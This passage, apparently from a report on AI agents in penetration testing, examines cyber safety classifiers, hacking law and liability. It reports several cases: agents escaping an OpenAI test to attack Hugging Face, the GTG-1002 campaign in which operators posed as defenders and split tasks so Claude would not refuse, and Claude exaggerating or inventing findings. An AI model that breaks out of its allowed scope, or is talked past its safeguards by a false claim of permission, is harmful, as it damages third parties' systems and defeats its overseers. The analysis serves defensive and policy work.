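The categories describe actions, and a single permitted test can fall into several of them. When Petrie's agent scans Ashby's website, the work is low-risk. Running the exploit on the forgotten server and trying the password on the file server are both high-risk. Copying a marker file out of the network could look like exfiltration, which is prohibited when the data is stolen. Her marker file isn't stolen, but the agent may move it with the same commands an attacker would use to steal data.

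Anthropic prohibits actions that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including exfiltration and ways of avoiding security software, but it blocks them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

For high-risk work, Anthropic admits that the actions alone do not show whether someone is running a permitted test or an attack, because testers design their actions to imitate attacks. The difference lies in context that the commands do not contain, which the company summarizes as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

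Anthropic therefore aims to block all penetration testing with Fable 5 rather than pick out the attackers among the testers. If that worked perfectly, the detection rate and the false-positive rate for this group would both be 100%, so the difference between them would be zero. The limit allows a difference of zero at any distance, even if testers and attackers behave identically. Such a filter can deny attackers a capability only by denying it to Petrie too.

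When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, most of Anthropic's products send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Petrie might still get help with part of her test, though from a less capable agent.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between categories, so Anthropic moves the boundary towards the harmless side and calls the added area the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

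The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may only get a user into the margin, where most work is harmless. The user would need a more powerful one to reach the dangerous capabilities beyond it.

Training a filter to block more attacks can also make it flag more harmless requests. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so by its account the technique gave attackers nothing new. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary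 coding and debugging.

A wide margin can still be reasonable when a missed attack does much more harm than a mistaken block. Suppose a filter cannot tell testers from attackers, and one session in 100 is malicious. Blocking everyone does more good than harm if stopping a malicious session prevents more than 99 times the damage caused by blocking a legitimate one. That may well be true when the agent could shut down a hospital. It is less likely when the blocked user is the hospital's own tester and the block leaves a weakness unrepaired.

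The calculation should count only the damage that the block prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model within minutes, blocking achieves little. Anthropic applied this reasoning when it set Fable 5's rules for finding weaknesses. It wanted to stop the model from finding weaknesses that other widely available models could not find, and saw much less reason to block searches for weaknesses that those models could also find.

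### The responders at Hugging Face

In July 2026, filters hindered people defending their own systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. Its responders wanted AI agents to help them analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

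The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's network. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face concludes that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This is true of the filters its team encountered, but it probably overstates the difficulty. A responder's log contains commands that somebody has already run, often with times and results, and the responder asks for an explanation of them. An attacker usually wants the next command to run. An attacker could disguise a request as log analysis, but the two kinds of request should look different most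 of the time. Responders are therefore probably much easier to distinguish from attackers than testers are, and the filters were not making full use of that difference.

Anthropic's rules support this reading. They list log analysis, incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocking Hugging Face's work would have been a mistake even under Fable 5's wide margin. By September, Anthropic was reporting that its revised classifier triggered less often on incident response and containment. Better classifiers can evidently help responders even without information about their identity. It is harder to help Petrie this way because she does want the next command.

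The incident led to an argument about AI policy. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The disclosure itself was more moderate, stating that the experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

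Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, gives the same advice. Lee, who helped write a review of the incident, says on the SANS website, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is good advice because an application for looser safeguards can take days, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only about four.

### What the measured error rates mean

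AI companies and outside testers have published several figures on mistaken blocks, but none measures the share of permitted penetration testers whom a filter stops, the figure that would matter most to Petrie.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards switched to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure includes every correct block, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably weren't doing security work. If penetration tests made up 1% of sessions, the filter could have blocked every one of them and the overall rate could still have been well below 5%.

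A model can also check its own conversations for misuse. After each response, a short added instruction asks the model whether the conversation might be harmful, what kind of harm it might involve and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

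The gap of 77 percentage points between detection and false positives does not refute the pessimistic example with a distance of 0.2, because the two comparisons are between different groups. Zhang and colleagues did not know which conversations were really harmful, so they used a stronger classifier's verdicts as the standard. Their result shows that a check using less compute can reproduce most of that classifier's judgements about what looks harmful. Both may rate a permitted test and a criminal break-in as equally harmful.

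The method is still useful, partly because it can flag conversations for human review instead of blocking anyone. If its error rates held for a service where 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag 780 of those and 990 harmless ones. Investigators could then examine the flagged accounts for evidence that a single conversation lacks.

One outside study, the small, undated and unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, also measured blocks by putting 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43, or 36%, including all 15 questions on high-school biology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security. The computer-security result is encouraging, but a filter that wrongly blocked 18% of such questions would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty. The test also covered only textbook questions,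 and answering those is very different from running an exploit.

In April 2026 a security specialist asked Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, about interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The safeguards blocked the question as "violative cyber content", the specialist reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Programmers use such scripts every day, but an intruder could also hide a command in one, and the filter had little besides the question's wording to judge by. Public reports by researchers, including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, appear to confirm that Fable also blocks harmless security tasks, according to SC Media.

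With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes part of this reduction to a change in the rules, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software weaknesses and Fable 5 largely was not. Such a change can greatly reduce interruptions for legitimate users without making a classifier any better at recognising attackers.

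In Anthropic's early tests of the next version, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the safeguards are as strong as before, as the company believes, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and the older filters could have separated permitted work from attacks much better with the information available. But Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the improvement has mostly helped people whose work looks less like an attack than Petrie's does.

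The meaning of "false positive" also varies. Anthropic's system card uses the term for "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Since the company intends to block penetration testing, stopping Petrie's exploit counts as a correct decision. For Ashby, it is a false positive because the filter blocked legitimate work. A company can therefore report a falling false-positive rate while still blocking every permitted test.

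Better labels would be hard to get. To measure mistaken blocks on defensive coding, Anthropic had an AI model judge which of a sample of cyber-related sessions with two older models were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5, which has looser safeguards. This method is sensible for secure coding, where the purpose is often clear from the work, but in penetration testing a model that judges the same text is missing the same information as the filter.

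### What filters do well

Filters work best on actions that no permitted test needs, such as sending a ransom demand to a real victim, because almost only attackers take them. A company that gave up on filters because they cannot recognise Petrie would lose this protection.

Fable 5 complied with none of the clearly harmful requests made by one of Anthropic's outside partners, The Hacker News reports. The requests were about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding defences, and the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Each request was a single message, however, which is easier for a filter to judge than a long session in which an agent gradually works its way into a network.

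Filters can also withhold much of a model's capability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against part of an old version of the Firefox browser. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but its classifiers intervened consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so its results nearly matched those of the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, but this holds only for attackers who do not get past the classifiers.

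Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when a request has failed and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. The company has found no jailbreak of the most serious kind and describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. A real attacker has to spend time and money on such attempts, and the blocked requests may expose the attacker before any of them succeeds.

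Etay Maor, who works on threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, describes the safeguards to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". Maor values the delay but doubts that it will stop attackers with the time and resources to keep looking for another way in. That seems right, and the delay matters most for attackers with little skill, who may be unable to find a bypass themselves and whom capable agents would help the most.

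Records of actual misuse offer limited support for the claim that strict filters discourage attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models; the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed. If the strict filters did discourage these attackers from using Fable, the attackers still carried on with less capable models.

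## What permission means in law and who answers when an agent exceeds it

If somebody accused Petrie of hacking the forgotten server, a court would see her contract with Ashby, which a filter never does. The exploit her agent ran would prove very little, because Britain's main hacking law and America's both prohibit access without permission rather than particular techniques. Petrie can legally run an exploit against a client who has agreed to it, while a stranger who simply logs in with a stolen password commits a crime.

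### The British definition

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with the intention of getting access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The attempt does not have to succeed. If Petrie deliberately had her agent try the stored password on the payroll service, she would be guilty even if the supplier had changed the password a week earlier.

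She could go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is five years for someone who intends to go on to a more serious crime, such as fraud, and ten for someone who knowingly acts without permission and either means to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it.

Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. A scope therefore has legal as well as contractual force. Ashby's consent to one kind of access does not cover every other kind, and Ashby cannot authorise access to a system it has no right to control.

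Section 17(5) is part of the Act's definition of the offence, although Richard Hanstock, a barrister whose firm advises cybersecurity companies, writes in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that it supplies a defence. Because the section is part of the definition, the prosecution would have to prove that Petrie lacked permission and knew that she lacked it. She would not have to prove that she had it.

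Good intentions do not replace consent. Someone who finds Ashby's forgotten server by chance, and breaks in solely to judge how urgently to warn the company, commits the same offence as a thief. Hanstock reports that the government committed in December 2025 to a statutory defence for cybersecurity research, but the Act still contains none. Such a defence would help the person who found the server much more than Petrie, whose client has already consented.

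### American law after Van Buren

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. For years, courts disagreed about whether using a valid login for a forbidden purpose exceeded authorised access.

The Supreme Court settled that point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI operation. He had access to the database through his own login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and he received 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer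 crime law*.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. Under the government's reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting but break the law by opening it in the afternoon to write a job application. Barrett rejected this reading mainly because of the statute's wording, but also because it would make criminals of millions of people who read the news on a work computer.

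Under this test, a person's purpose does not affect whether their access is authorised. Petrie is not authorised to access the payroll service, however useful the result would be to Ashby. If Ashby gave her an account that could read the customer contracts and she sold them to a competitor, she would break her agreement and probably other laws, but on Barrett's reasoning she would not have exceeded her authorised access.

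In a footnote to the judgment, the majority declined to decide whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do, according to Project DISCO, a technology policy website. Many limits on a penetration test are written down but not technically enforced. Petrie is allowed to scan the warehouse system only between shifts, for example, but nothing in the network would stop her agent from scanning it at noon. A noon scan would clearly breach the rules of engagement, but it is uncertain whether it would also be a federal crime. A British court would face a similar question about whether a scan at noon is a different "kind" of access from the same scan at midnight.

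### Research without permission

The US Department of Justice has given security researchers whom no one has hired some of the protection that Britain has promised. In May 2022, its press release *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that class of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for weaknesses in order to extort the owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

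The policy restrains only federal prosecutors. The journalist Brian Krebs warns that a defendant cannot rely on it in court (quoted in Dissent, 2022, *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"*). *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (Ahn and Contarino, 2022) adds that the computer's owner may still be able to sue.

Researchers who use agents may find the second condition the hardest to meet. A person who checks one server by hand can stop at the first sign of trouble. Someone who has an agent test systems across the internet overnight, with no list of targets and no limit on what it may try, would struggle to argue that the work was designed to avoid harm, even if their motive was honest.

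### Supplying the tools

Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers making or passing on hacking tools. It applies to any "article", including programs and electronic data, and the offence again depends on what the person intended or believed.

Making, adapting or supplying an article is an offence if the person intends it to be used for hacking or to help with it. Supplying one is also an offence if the person believes it is likely to be used that way. Obtaining one is an offence if the person intends to use it for hacking or to pass it on for that purpose. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of two years.

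Selling the same program can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on the buyer. The developer of a testing harness can sell it to Petrie, but not to a customer who has asked whether it works on companies that don't know about the test. This is a sensible way to treat dual use, because banning the program would also stop Petrie from buying it.

The "likely to be used" test in section 3A works less well for a tool that anyone can download, because the wording leaves unclear whether it refers to any copy or to each particular copy. Someone who publishes a popular open-source harness can be almost certain that somebody will misuse a copy, so under the first reading, publishing Metasploit would be a crime. Under the second, a tool's author would almost never be guilty, since most downloads are presumably harmless.

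The published parameters of an open-weight model are electronic data, so they could presumably count as an article. It is less clear that a company supplies an article when customers send requests to a model on its computers and never receive a copy. Either way, the company's belief about the customer would be central, so it has a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to find out who its customers are.

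### Whose consent counts

Ashby owns its office network, so its IT manager can agree to a test of it. Consent is more complicated when a company rents its servers, as many do. Suppose a hosting company runs the machine behind Ashby's booking site. Ashby controls access to the bookings, and can probably consent to Petrie reading them. But for acts that might impair a computer, section 17(8) requires consent from someone who is responsible for the machine and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. On a shared server, that is likely to be the host. If Petrie's agent broke out of Ashby's site into the software that manages all the host's customers, Ashby's consent would not cover that.

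The payroll service is harder still, because Ashby has some rights there. Its staff log in every month, and it can presumably decide which of them may see its records. But those rights don't entitle it to let an outsider search the supplier's software for weaknesses, and the supplier also holds other employers' records. Ashby could ask the supplier to join the test, or accept a report from a test the supplier has already commissioned. In the meantime, Petrie was right to record the password as an unproven risk.

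Permission may also not cover every company involved in a test. Ashby gave permission to Petrie's firm, but the firm may use a testing platform owned by another company, which may send requests to an AI company. Hanstock warns that a firm may have no right to pass its permission on to such a platform. The platform's owner could then be sending attack traffic to Ashby without permission. A client can avoid this problem by naming the platform in the rules of engagement.

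### The arrests in Iowa

Sometimes two authorities disagree about who may give permission. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, sheriff's deputies found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its security, including at its buildings. The men showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and officials named in it confirmed by telephone that the job was real.

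The sheriff had them arrested anyway. The courthouse belonged to the county, and in his view the state had no power to let anyone break into it. DeMercurio and Wynn spent the night in jail and faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Their client then weakened their position by saying publicly that it had not intended or expected the test to include forced entry. The dispute was therefore about both whether the state could consent to a test of that building and how much it had consented to.

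Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The payment suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrests before a jury, but no court decided which authority had the right to consent.

The two men were charged with entering a building, so the hacking statutes were not at issue. In a similar dispute over a computer, the wording of those statutes would favour the tester. The British definition requires consent from "any person" entitled to control the access, which seems to mean that one entitled owner's consent is enough even if another objects. Under the US Department of Justice's charging policy, federal prosecutors will not charge unauthorised access if anyone with the authority to permit it did so, or if the defendant did not know the facts that made it unauthorised.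 But both rules depend on someone having already worked out who had authority, which the state and the sheriff disagreed about.

DeMercurio and Wynn had a genuine letter and contacts who answered the telephone at night. They were prosecuted anyway, though this evidence was enough to end the case after four and a half months. A tester can reduce the risk by getting signatures from everyone with a plausible claim to the system and having the client specify the methods most likely to alarm people. An AI agent that receives only a sentence claiming that the work is authorised has far less evidence of permission than the deputies had.

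### When the agent chooses the target

A human tester normally decides which machine to try next, but an agent can make that choice itself. Hanstock argues that British law has not settled whether a client's permission covers actions an agent chose for itself, and knows of no reported case. Some testing contracts now expressly promise that the permission extends to autonomous activity, but no court has ruled on those clauses.

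The problem seems smaller when the agent stays within scope. Ashby consented to access to its file server, and that consent probably still holds if software, rather than Petrie, picked the server from a list. A careful client would still want the clause, since it is easy to add and prevents a dispute over consent.

Access outside the scope of the test is unauthorised whether a person or the agent chose it, but it may not be possible to convict anyone. Section 1 requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person, and its operator may not have known about the decision. The table shows how Section 1 would probably apply to Petrie.

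| What happens | Is the access authorised? | Does Petrie know? | Likely result under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a machine on Ashby's list without asking her | Yes | Not relevant | No offence |
| She approves a login to the payroll service | No | Yes | Offence |
| The agent logs in to the payroll service while she is asleep, against her instructions | No | No | Probably no offence |
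| She sees the login in the morning and tells the agent to continue | No | Yes | Offence from then on |
| She tells the agent to break into anything it can find, whoever owns it | No | Yes | Offence |

The last row is straightforward because the operator's intention does not have to concern any particular computer, so an operator who leaves the choice of victim to an agent can still be liable under the Act.

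The third row shows a gap. A court might also ask whether Petrie caused the login when she started the agent or only when the agent sent the password, because the Act requires her to know that the access is unauthorised at the time she causes the computer to act. If she strongly suspected that the agent would stray and deliberately avoided checking, a court might treat that as knowledge. Carelessness alone would probably not be enough. Section 3, which covers impairing a computer, extends to recklessness about the damage, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

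The American statute has a similar gap, since it requires intentional access. This is probably the right result for an honest operator, because prison is a harsh response to a software failure. But the payroll supplier, which has had an intruder in its system, still doesn't know who will pay for the investigation.

### Four parties who might answer for it

Happe and colleagues compare two ways of assigning moral responsibility for an agent's actions. One borrows from principal-agent liability, which holds a person who delegates a task responsible for the foreseeable actions of whoever carries it out. Under this approach, Petrie would be responsible for anything she could have expected her agent to do, and she could never pass all of that responsibility to the maker of the harness or the model. She would have a good defense, however, if her tools were not what they appeared to be, for example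 if the model contained a hidden backdoor.

The other is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distributed moral responsibility, which covers cases where many people's actions, each neither good nor bad in itself, combine to do harm. Someone at Ashby saves a password in a file, a developer publishes a harness, an AI company releases a more persistent model, and Petrie starts a test before going home. None of these acts is terrible, but together they lead to a break-in at the payroll supplier. On Floridi's account, everyone who causally contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though further reasons can override this.

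Happe and colleagues test this account with a thought experiment. A developer builds a testing agent with the best safeguards available to keep it within scope. Years later, a user replaces the model, or the AI company upgrades it, and the new model gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The developer is still part of the cause, but Happe and colleagues conclude that the case for blame is weak, because it would hold the developer to account for facts that did not exist when they built the agent.

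That conclusion is right for the case they describe, but real cases will seldom be so simple. A developer may be unable to foresee exactly how a future model will escape a limit, though it is now common knowledge that users will install stronger models. A developer who keeps an agent in scope only by asking the model to stay there is relying on the part of the system most likely to change. That mistake was understandable in 2023, but it is much harder to excuse after the escapes from test environments in 2026.

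Floridi's approach identifies everyone who ought to help repair the damage and prevent a repetition. It is a poor guide to punishment, because it would treat the employee who saved a password the same as the person who launched the agent. Foreseeability distinguishes between these two people better, as long as one applies it to each party and not only to the operator.

| Party | What it controls | When the case against it is strongest |
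|---|---|---|
| Petrie, the operator | Instructions, supervision and stopping the test | She set no limits or ignored a warning |
| Ashby, the client | The scope and the list of addresses | It listed a system that it had no right to offer |
| The harness maker | Technical limits on the agent's actions | It sold a scope limit that it knew was unreliable |
| The model company | Training, updates and safeguards | It knew that the model ignored limits and did not warn customers |

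Contracts can shift costs between some of these parties. Petrie's firm might promise to pay for any damage outside the scope, or Ashby might accept the risk in return for a lower price. Hanstock points out that such terms do not bind outsiders whose systems the agent touched. The payroll supplier never signed anything, so it can bring a claim against whichever party the general law allows.

Assigning responsibility first requires knowing what happened. An agent may start twenty sub-agents that exist for only seconds, and the main record of their work may be a log that the system produced. Hanstock tells clients to ask whether they could prove on whose behalf, and under what authority, an agent was acting when it did harm. Giving each sub-agent its own identity and keeping a log that the agent cannot alter would help an honest operator at least as much as an investigator.

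In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how the EU's AI Act already gives separate obligations to companies that provide models, companies that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. Each party depends on information from the others, and agents widen the gaps in what each one knows. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not solve this "many hands" problem. Most of the Act's substantive duties also apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not in that category. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

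Hanstock suggests a different model, taken from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While an approved self-driving feature is switched on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and responsibility passes to the company that put the vehicle on the road. A similar rule might suit a commercial testing service that chooses its own model, harness and limits. It would be dangerous as a general rule, because an attacker could claim the same immunity. The comparison suggests a remedy, which is to hold the company responsible for how the agent behaves within its instructions and the operator responsible for the targets they choose.

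### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest legal dispute about an agent that left its scope began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had the right to let its agents attack its own test environment, but that right did not extend to another company's servers, and nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to let the agents enter them.

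The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is a civil suit about how OpenAI ran its business, so it avoids the problem of proving knowledge that hacking law would raise. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to rights the community shares. California can therefore argue that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about its precautions, without proving that any employee intended a break-in.

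According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

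OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI has too.

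California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer as a violation, but the order to change OpenAI's practices is probably the more important demand.

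The allegations remain unproven. Other states are investigating, and in August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the same attack. The Irreplaceable Education Fund has separately sued five AI developers under the same California statute (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

Even a clear victory for California would leave much of Petrie's problem unsolved. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and was responsible for the environment, so it had no customer or outside operator to blame. But a commercial penetration test involves four separate parties, and each can blame the other three.

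### The draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make model developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

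A rule like this would fill part of the gap left by the hacking statutes. If an agent logged in to the payroll service against Petrie's instructions, the supplier could seek compensation from the model's developer without showing that anybody knew about the login. The developer is usually better able to pay than a small testing firm, and it can improve the model for every customer at once. The rule fits deliberate attacks less well, because "unintended" poorly describes what a model does when it obeys an operator's order to break in.

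The obvious objection is that the developer would pay for mistakes about a scope it had never seen. Petrie might have typed the wrong address, or Ashby might have listed a server it had sold. A fair rule would let the developer recover money from whoever made the mistake, and would take account of whether the operator had switched off the limits supplied with the agent. These provisions would give the developer good reason to ask Petrie for the scope before her agent started work, and to keep a copy. Without them, the developer's cheapest protection would be to refuse penetration testing altogether, as Anthropic already aims to do with Fable 5.

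## Why an agent cannot check a claim of permission

Petrie could paste her rules of engagement into the prompt before the test starts, or upload the letter that Ashby signed. Both documents would be genuine, but the model could not confirm that. Permission depends on what people agreed to in a contract, and the model receives only text, which an intruder could have typed just as easily.

### What the model would need to know

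To confirm that Petrie may run her exploit, the model would need answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Who could confirm the answer | Why the prompt does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ashby control this machine? | Ashby or its hosting company | Ashby may rent the machine or have sold it |
| Did someone entitled to consent sign the agreement? | Ashby's management | Anyone can type a name and a job title |
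| Is the user really Petrie? | Petrie's firm | An intruder can copy a genuine letter |
| Does the agreement allow this method today? | Ashby and Petrie's firm | The user can change a date or leave out a page |
| Does the consent still stand? | Ashby's IT manager | A client can stop a test by telephone |

A model can still check an uploaded letter for expired dates or a missing address, which would catch many of an honest tester's mistakes, but a forger would get those details right. Some attackers also keep similar paperwork for their own use. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who kept a scope file for each target and had agents add confirmed findings to a running report. To an agent that read only those files, the operation would have looked like a well-organised penetration test.

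The deputies in Iowa could phone the officials named in the testers' letter. An agent with a phone line could do the same, but if the letter were forged, the number in it would reach the forger's accomplice. The agent would have to find Ashby's number independently and reach someone with the authority to consent. A person at the AI company could do this before the test, but it is a lot to expect of a model during the test, when it has just found a password.

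Software can check some kinds of permission. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a digitally signed token that lists the permitted machines, the limit on the agent's actions, the period of validity and the operator's identity. The system checks every action against the token before running it, and nothing that happens during the test can widen the scope. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the token since a particular key signed it, but not that the key's holder had any right to offer Ashby's machines for testing. Somebody still has to establish that right outside the software.

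### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, a group of spies used a false claim of permission to get an AI agent to break into real organisations. The main account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, whose model the spies used. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state.

The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a harness around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source testing tools. Claude's training should have led it to refuse the work, so the operators posed as employees of security firms and convinced the model that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and hid the wider purpose from the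 agents doing them.

Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. Petrie supervises her agent in much the same way, so a record of human approvals would not have exposed the spies.

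The pretence lasted long enough for the campaign to launch, but Anthropic noticed the sustained activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic, quoted in Fortune (2025), said human hackers could not match that speed. Such speed is good evidence that an agent is at work, but a permitted test with many sub-agents can also be very fast, so it is poor evidence of a crime. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes of an early-detection system.

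Claude also made the spies' work harder, because they had to check everything it reported. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery. Even so, by September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Public agent frameworks now supply much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build.

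### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many outside experts did not believe that AI had done so much of the work. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the account "made up" and others accused Anthropic of exaggeration. The security specialists Daniel Card, Kevin Beaumont and Dan Tentler were among the doubters, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get results from these models that other users could not.

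Critics also complained about the lack of evidence. One consultant quoted by The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that would help other organisations look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that would protect it from competitors.

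The complaint about evidence is the stronger one. Anthropic had the records of what Claude did, and outsiders could not check its figure of 80 to 90%. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign takes its details from Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because the ten minutes a person spends choosing a victim may matter more to an attack than four hours of scanning by an agent.

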